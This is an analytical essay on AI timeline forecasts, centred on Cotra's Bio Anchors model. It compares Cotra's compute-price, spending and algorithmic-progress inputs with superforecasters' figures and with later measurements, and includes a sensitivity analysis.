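In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated when the fastest supercomputer would match a human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections that carry roughly 100 signals a second. At 5 bits per signal, that is around 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest machine of late 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so the gap was about 16 doublings. Bostrom expected supercomputers to close it by about 2015 if speed doubled every 12 months, or by about 2024 if it doubled every 18. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, between the two dates.

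Falling prices explain only part of the growth in supercomputer speed. By 2012 the fastest supercomputer was over 6,000 times as fast as the fastest in 1997, while ordinary computers, at the pace of the time, would have improved only about 120-fold. Much of the difference came from governments buying bigger machines. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom argued that the relevant measure is how much computing a fixed sum buys, and on that measure progress was a good deal slower.

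In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) considered a much larger project, which would repeat evolution's search for intelligence on a computer. They estimated that the world's animals, mostly insects, have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. To simulate a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year, a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest computer of 2012 reached 10¹⁶.

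Ordinary computers were then getting ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, they would take 100 years to reach the low end of the range and almost 190 to reach the high end. Multiplying out the figures in the paper gives a low end nearer 10³⁴, which would add 20 years. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not be enough. Economic growth of 5% a year would help little, because it would multiply budgets by only about 130 in a century, and the shortfall is a factor of at least 10¹⁵.

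A search more efficient than evolution's could reduce the computation far more, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is equivalent to 6.7 years, so the uncertainty about methods alone spans more than 130 years.

In *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), Peter McCluskey expected large organisations to start paying for an AI as capable as a human when the price of running it fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. Published estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of a million, so the hardware would have cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour in 2015. From the highest price, reaching $100,000 would take four tenfold drops. That puts the upper bound at 2063 if each drop takes 12 years, the slow end of the recent trend, or 2031 if each takes 4 years, the fast end.

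A price of $100,000 an hour comes to $876 million a year, or about 0.001% of world output in 2015, the same share as the routine threshold in the baseline case. If that budget had grown with the world economy at 2.5% a year, the upper bound would have come five or six years sooner. McCluskey had almost no confidence in forecasts of either prices or budgets that far ahead. The middle of the estimates implied that the hardware was already affordable in 2017, so most of the uncertainty came from the size of the project.

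### How Bio Anchors works

Bio Anchors turns the same reasoning into a probability for each year. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes its core as a model with three factors: the computation needed to train advanced AI with the algorithms of 2020, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that need, and the computation that somebody can afford. For any year,

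chance that the AI is affordable = chance that (FLOP needed in 2020 × reduction from better algorithms) ≤ FLOP per dollar × spending on the largest run

Cotra spread probability over six hypotheses about the FLOP needed, most of them based on a biological comparison. Three of the six, with a combined probability of 65%, assume a neural network on the scale of the human brain and differ in how far ahead the AI has to learn to plan. Another 10% goes to the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history, which is close to the project that Shulman and Bostrom had considered. Cotra also left a 10% chance that none of the hypotheses would be enough.

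The right-hand side of the formula expresses the affordability argument, except that the budget depends on US output instead of world output. The next table compares Cotra's inputs from 2025 onward with alternatives from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters", who had unusually accurate records in earlier contests. The table uses the superforecasters' median answers.

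| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Limit on FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ | Not asked |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Spending ceiling | 1% of US output | Not asked |
| Growth of US output | 3% a year | Not asked |
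| Time for the computation needed to halve | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

One of these inputs, Cotra's doubling time for spending, is 2 years in one published version of the model and 2.5 years in another. According to Hadshar, who compared the two sets of forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra estimated 2 years for the period up to 2040 and expected slower growth afterwards.

Some figures in the superforecasters' column are also indirect estimates. Hadshar inferred the longer-term rates for prices and spending from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and the rate for algorithms comes from a question about a single image-recognition test. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions.

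### The calculation for 2050

With Cotra's inputs, prices halve ten times between 2025 and 2050, so a dollar buys 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending reaches the ceiling in about 2043 if it doubles every 2 years, or by 2048 if it doubles every 2.5, so the disagreement about the doubling time makes no difference to the result for 2050. The ceiling was $233 billion in 2021. Growing at 3% a year, it reaches about $550 billion in 2050. The largest affordable run is then

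4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × $5.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

With the superforecasters' inputs, prices halve about six times and spending doubles about three times:

4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar × $2.8 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁸ FLOP

The next table repeats the calculation for two other years. For Cotra, it uses the 2-year doubling time.

| Year | FLOP per dollar, Cotra / superforecasters | Largest run, Cotra / superforecasters | FLOP affordable, Cotra / superforecasters |
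|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ / 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion / $53 million | 9 × 10²⁷ / 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ / 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | $550 billion / $275 million | 2 × 10³² / 10²⁸ |
| 2100 | 10²⁴ / 2.3 × 10²³ | $2.4 trillion / $17 billion | 2 × 10³⁶ / 4 × 10³³ |

The run Cotra forecasts for 2050 is about 17,000 times as large as the superforecasters'. The forecasts differ by a factor of 2,000 on spending and by a factor of less than 9 on computing prices, so spending explains almost four-fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale. In 2030 spending explains the whole gap, because the superforecasters' lower starting price cancels out their slower rate of improvement.

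If US output grew at 5% a year from 2025 instead of 3%, the spending ceiling in 2050 would be about 1.6 times as high, and so would the amount of computation that Cotra's funders could afford. Falling computing prices produce the same gain in under two years. The superforecasters' result would not change, because their $275 million run is 0.0005% of US output, far below the ceiling.

Hadshar ran the full model with both sets of inputs and also found that spending growth caused most of the difference. Cotra's inputs give a 46% chance that the AI is affordable by 2050, compared with 20% for the superforecasters' median inputs and 7% to 32% for the ends of their range. The median date for transformative AI is 2050 with Cotra's inputs and about 2090 with the superforecasters' median inputs. By 2100 the two probabilities are closer, at 78% and 60%. One reason is that hardware in Cotra's forecast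 reaches the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar in about 2078 and stops getting cheaper, while hardware in the superforecasters' forecast keeps getting cheaper and narrows the gap.

The superforecasters would not accept the 60%, or even the 35% that the model gives for 2070 with their inputs. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability for transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI after which world output rises by more than 15% in a year, a far more demanding test than being able to pay for a training run. Some of their answers were also hard to reconcile. For example, they gave growth above 15% a 3% chance by 2100 but a slightly higher chance by 2070.

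### Why the forecasters disagreed

Cotra started from how much a company or government might eventually be willing to spend on transformative AI. Many of the superforecasters instead took the cost of the largest training runs of 2022 and applied a modest multiplier. Both methods are reasonable, but Cotra's assumes that funders will come to believe transformative AI would be very valuable, while the superforecasters' assumes that funders will go on behaving roughly as before.

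The forecasters disagreed less about prices than the two halving times suggest. According to Hadshar, Cotra included gains specific to machine learning, such as shorter number formats, which the tournament's question about ordinary processor prices left out. In the longer run, they disagreed mostly about technologies that nobody yet makes at scale, such as computing with light. Cotra expected some of them to arrive in time to keep prices falling, but warned that the price forecast was the weakest in the report, particularly after 2040.

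In 2022 Cotra raised the starting figure for FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, 9.5 times the original. The increase corrected three assumptions behind the 2020 figure and did not reflect a change of trend. That figure had assumed an older chip, higher rental prices than large companies had to pay, and chips that worked at a third of their top speed instead of half. Together the corrections had the same effect as about eight years of falling prices at Cotra's own rate. Uncertainty about even the present price of computing therefore mattered more than the difference between 3% and 5% growth.

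### Which inputs have held up

Cotra's spending forecast was much closer than the superforecasters'. By 2025–2026, the largest known run had cost around $400 million to $820 million, depending on the estimate. That is 40–80% of Cotra's $1 billion but 11 to 23 times the superforecasters' $35 million. Even their most aggressive figure was $70 million, although they were forecasting only two years ahead. Hadshar found that actual spending had already passed their median in 2023. They made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off much of the later investment.

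But Cotra's forecast that spending would grow 41% a year after 2025 now looks slow. At the recent pace, spending would reach the ceiling in the early or mid-2030s rather than the 2040s.

Cotra's estimate of the price halving time was also close, at the midpoint of the best-supported range for AI hardware. The superforecasters' estimate of 4.1 years is well outside that range, although their question covered a broader class of processors.

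The level of prices is harder to judge, because which forecast was closer depends on how intensively and for how long developers use their chips. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that both sides had forecast too little computing per dollar, and that Cotra's revised figure would prove more accurate. Epoch AI's estimate at the time was about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. However, an H100 bought for $26,000 has to run at top speed for about three and a half years to deliver that much. At 35% of top speed for two years, the assumptions Cottier used for training costs, it delivers about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This is twice Cotra's 2020 figure, less than a quarter of her revised one, and close to the superforecasters' figure.

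In a 2023 personal assessment, Hadshar expected Cotra to be closer on prices and spending, but the superforecasters to be closer on algorithms. Their 1.6-year halving time looks better than Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years, since the estimated halving time for training language models is under eight months. This was fairly lucky, though, because the superforecasters were asked only about progress on one image-recognition test up to 2030.

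### Is the model a wrapper around Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that all of this detail distracts from one assumption. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the objection, Cotra's model depends almost entirely on the belief that Moore's law will continue indefinitely. If computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, somebody can eventually afford almost any project, even a simulation of evolution. The biological comparisons would then affect only when that happens.

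Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in 2026 that every forecast has background assumptions. Bio Anchors also assumes that no asteroid destroys civilisation first. The model is still useful to a reader who accepts that prices keep falling, because it calculates when the computation becomes affordable. Alexander added that AI seems on course to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption will hardly have mattered.

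Nostalgebraist's objection describes Cotra's inputs well for the second half of the century and is about half right for the first. Between 2025 and 2050, the largest affordable run grows about 560,000-fold, with falling prices and rising spending contributing about equally, by factors of 1,024 and about 550. From 2050 to 2100, with spending at its ceiling, falling prices contribute a factor of about 2,400 and economic growth a factor of only about 4.

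The assumption is less accurate for the past few years, when cheaper hardware accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in computing used for the largest AI training runs, measured on a logarithmic scale. Higher spending accounted for most of the rest.

Alexander's asteroid comparison is weaker. A forecaster can ignore an asteroid strike before 2050 because it is extremely unlikely, but a serious slowdown in the fall of computing prices is more likely, for the reasons given earlier: rising research costs, the energy limit and dependence on AI spending. A forecast that assumes prices will keep falling should therefore give a wider range of dates. The claim that human-level AI will arrive before prices stop falling is itself a forecast, so it can't yet count as evidence that the assumption was harmless.

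Nostalgebraist made another point, almost in passing, that turned out to be more important. Part of the forecast relied on an estimate of algorithmic progress that came mainly from one paper about image recognition, and Cotra had acknowledged that this component had the least research behind it.

### Algorithms improved much faster than forecast

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" tracked how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers can improve performance on a narrow test directly, whereas nobody could yet test methods on a transformative AI. Such an AI might also need progress on several problems at once.

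This adjustment went in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task compared with improving the best models.

John Crox compared forecasts with outcomes in 2025. He worked with a later model by Davidson that extends Bio Anchors by letting AI speed up research on AI. It measures progress in effective compute, which Open Philanthropy defines as

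effective compute = software × physical compute

For instance, if algorithms become three times as efficient and developers use four times as many FLOP, effective compute grows twelvefold. Using Epoch AI's data, Crox found that effective compute was actually growing at about this rate each year, whereas Davidson's original settings produced growth of only about 2.5-fold a year.

Cotra's inputs from 2025 imply almost the same slow growth as Davidson's. The table shows each rate as a yearly multiple, with recent measurements from earlier sections in the last column.

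| Source of growth | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2–3.5 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2–1.4 | 1.5 | About 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3–2.6 | 2.0 | 8–16 |

According to Astral Codex Ten, Crox's comparison shows that Cotra and Davidson were close on prices and spending but far off on algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved by 200%. The assessment of spending is fair to Cotra for the years up to 2025, because the 2020 forecast had spending more than doubling each year until then. It is too generous if applied to the growth that Cotra expected afterwards.

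Alexander also says that Crox moved the model's date for human-level AI to 2030 by putting in Epoch AI's numbers. By Crox's own account, those numbers alone produced only about half of this shift, bringing the date for full automation of the economy forward from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from a separate estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cut the computation assumed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data, and his scenarios range from 2026 to 2035.

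One wrong input explains much of the error in these forecasts, but perhaps not all of it. The measurements show that Cotra's rates were too low, but nobody yet knows how much computation human-level AI requires, so the date that the right rates would have given is still unknown.

### What the sensitivity analysis missed

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see which ones affect the result. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers an interactive version of the model where they could enter their own. Even so, according to Astral Codex Ten, the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

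The following table shows a simple test of this kind. Suppose a project needs exactly the effective compute that Cotra's inputs provide in 2050, with better algorithms halving the computation needed every 2.5 years. Each row changes one assumption and ignores any limit on algorithmic progress.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the project becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| US output grows 5% a year instead of 3% | 2049 |
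| Spending grows 2.5-fold a year until it reaches the ceiling | 2050 |
| Spending ceiling of 0.1% of output instead of 1% | 2054 |
| Computing prices halve every 1.74 years | 2046 |
| Computing prices halve every 4.1 years | 2056 |
| FLOP per dollar starts at Cotra's 2022 figure | 2046 |
| Superforecasters' spending | 2062 |
| Computation needed halves every 16 months, as in the AlexNet study | 2043 |
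| Computation needed falls threefold a year | 2037 |

A forecaster who varied only prices and economic growth, the two trends in the basic affordability argument, would have put the date between about 2045 and 2056. That range makes the forecast look more robust than it is, because it holds algorithmic progress fixed and so leaves out the largest change in the table. Using the AlexNet figure without Cotra's adjustment would have brought the date forward by seven years, so the adjustment caused about half of the 13-year error from algorithms.

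The range that a forecaster tries for each input matters as much as the choice of inputs. Hastily chosen figures should get wider ranges than well-studied trends, because an input that rests on one paper and an intuitive adjustment could easily be several times too high or too low. Forecasters naturally tend to do the opposite, because they know the competing estimates for the trends they have studied and treat the hasty figure as a detail.

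In a related criticism quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn said he thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the halving time of prices and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed numbers instead of uncertain quantities that change over time. If Cotra had used a wide probability distribution for algorithmic progress, the model would have given more weight to early dates, even with the same central estimate.

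Changing one input at a time can also hide an error. Faster spending growth has no effect in the table because spending reaches the same ceiling well before 2050 either way. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the project becomes affordable before spending reaches the ceiling, and faster spending growth brings the date forward further, from 2037 to 2035.

The version of the model used for the superforecasters' inputs also limits the total gain from better algorithms, to a factor of between 100 and 100,000 depending on the hypothesis. In the simple test, threefold yearly progress gives a date of 2039 if the limit is 100,000, but the date stays at 2050 if the limit is 1,000, because the algorithms reach it in a little over six years. Correcting the rate of progress without changing the limit can therefore make the rate seem unimportant, which may be why Hadshar found that adjusting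 the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress barely changed the results.

The amount of computation needed is the remaining large uncertainty, and the tournament did not ask about it. Hadshar warns that the model is very sensitive to this amount, while Alexander thinks the choice among the biological comparisons mattered little. Both can be right, because the effect depends on how fast effective compute grows. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth implied by Cotra's inputs, a project that needs ten times as much computation becomes affordable two and a half years later. Once spending has reached the ceiling, the delay is nearly four years. At the recent pace of around tenfold a year, it is only about one year. With the superforecasters' prices and spending and no further algorithmic progress, the delay would be nine years.
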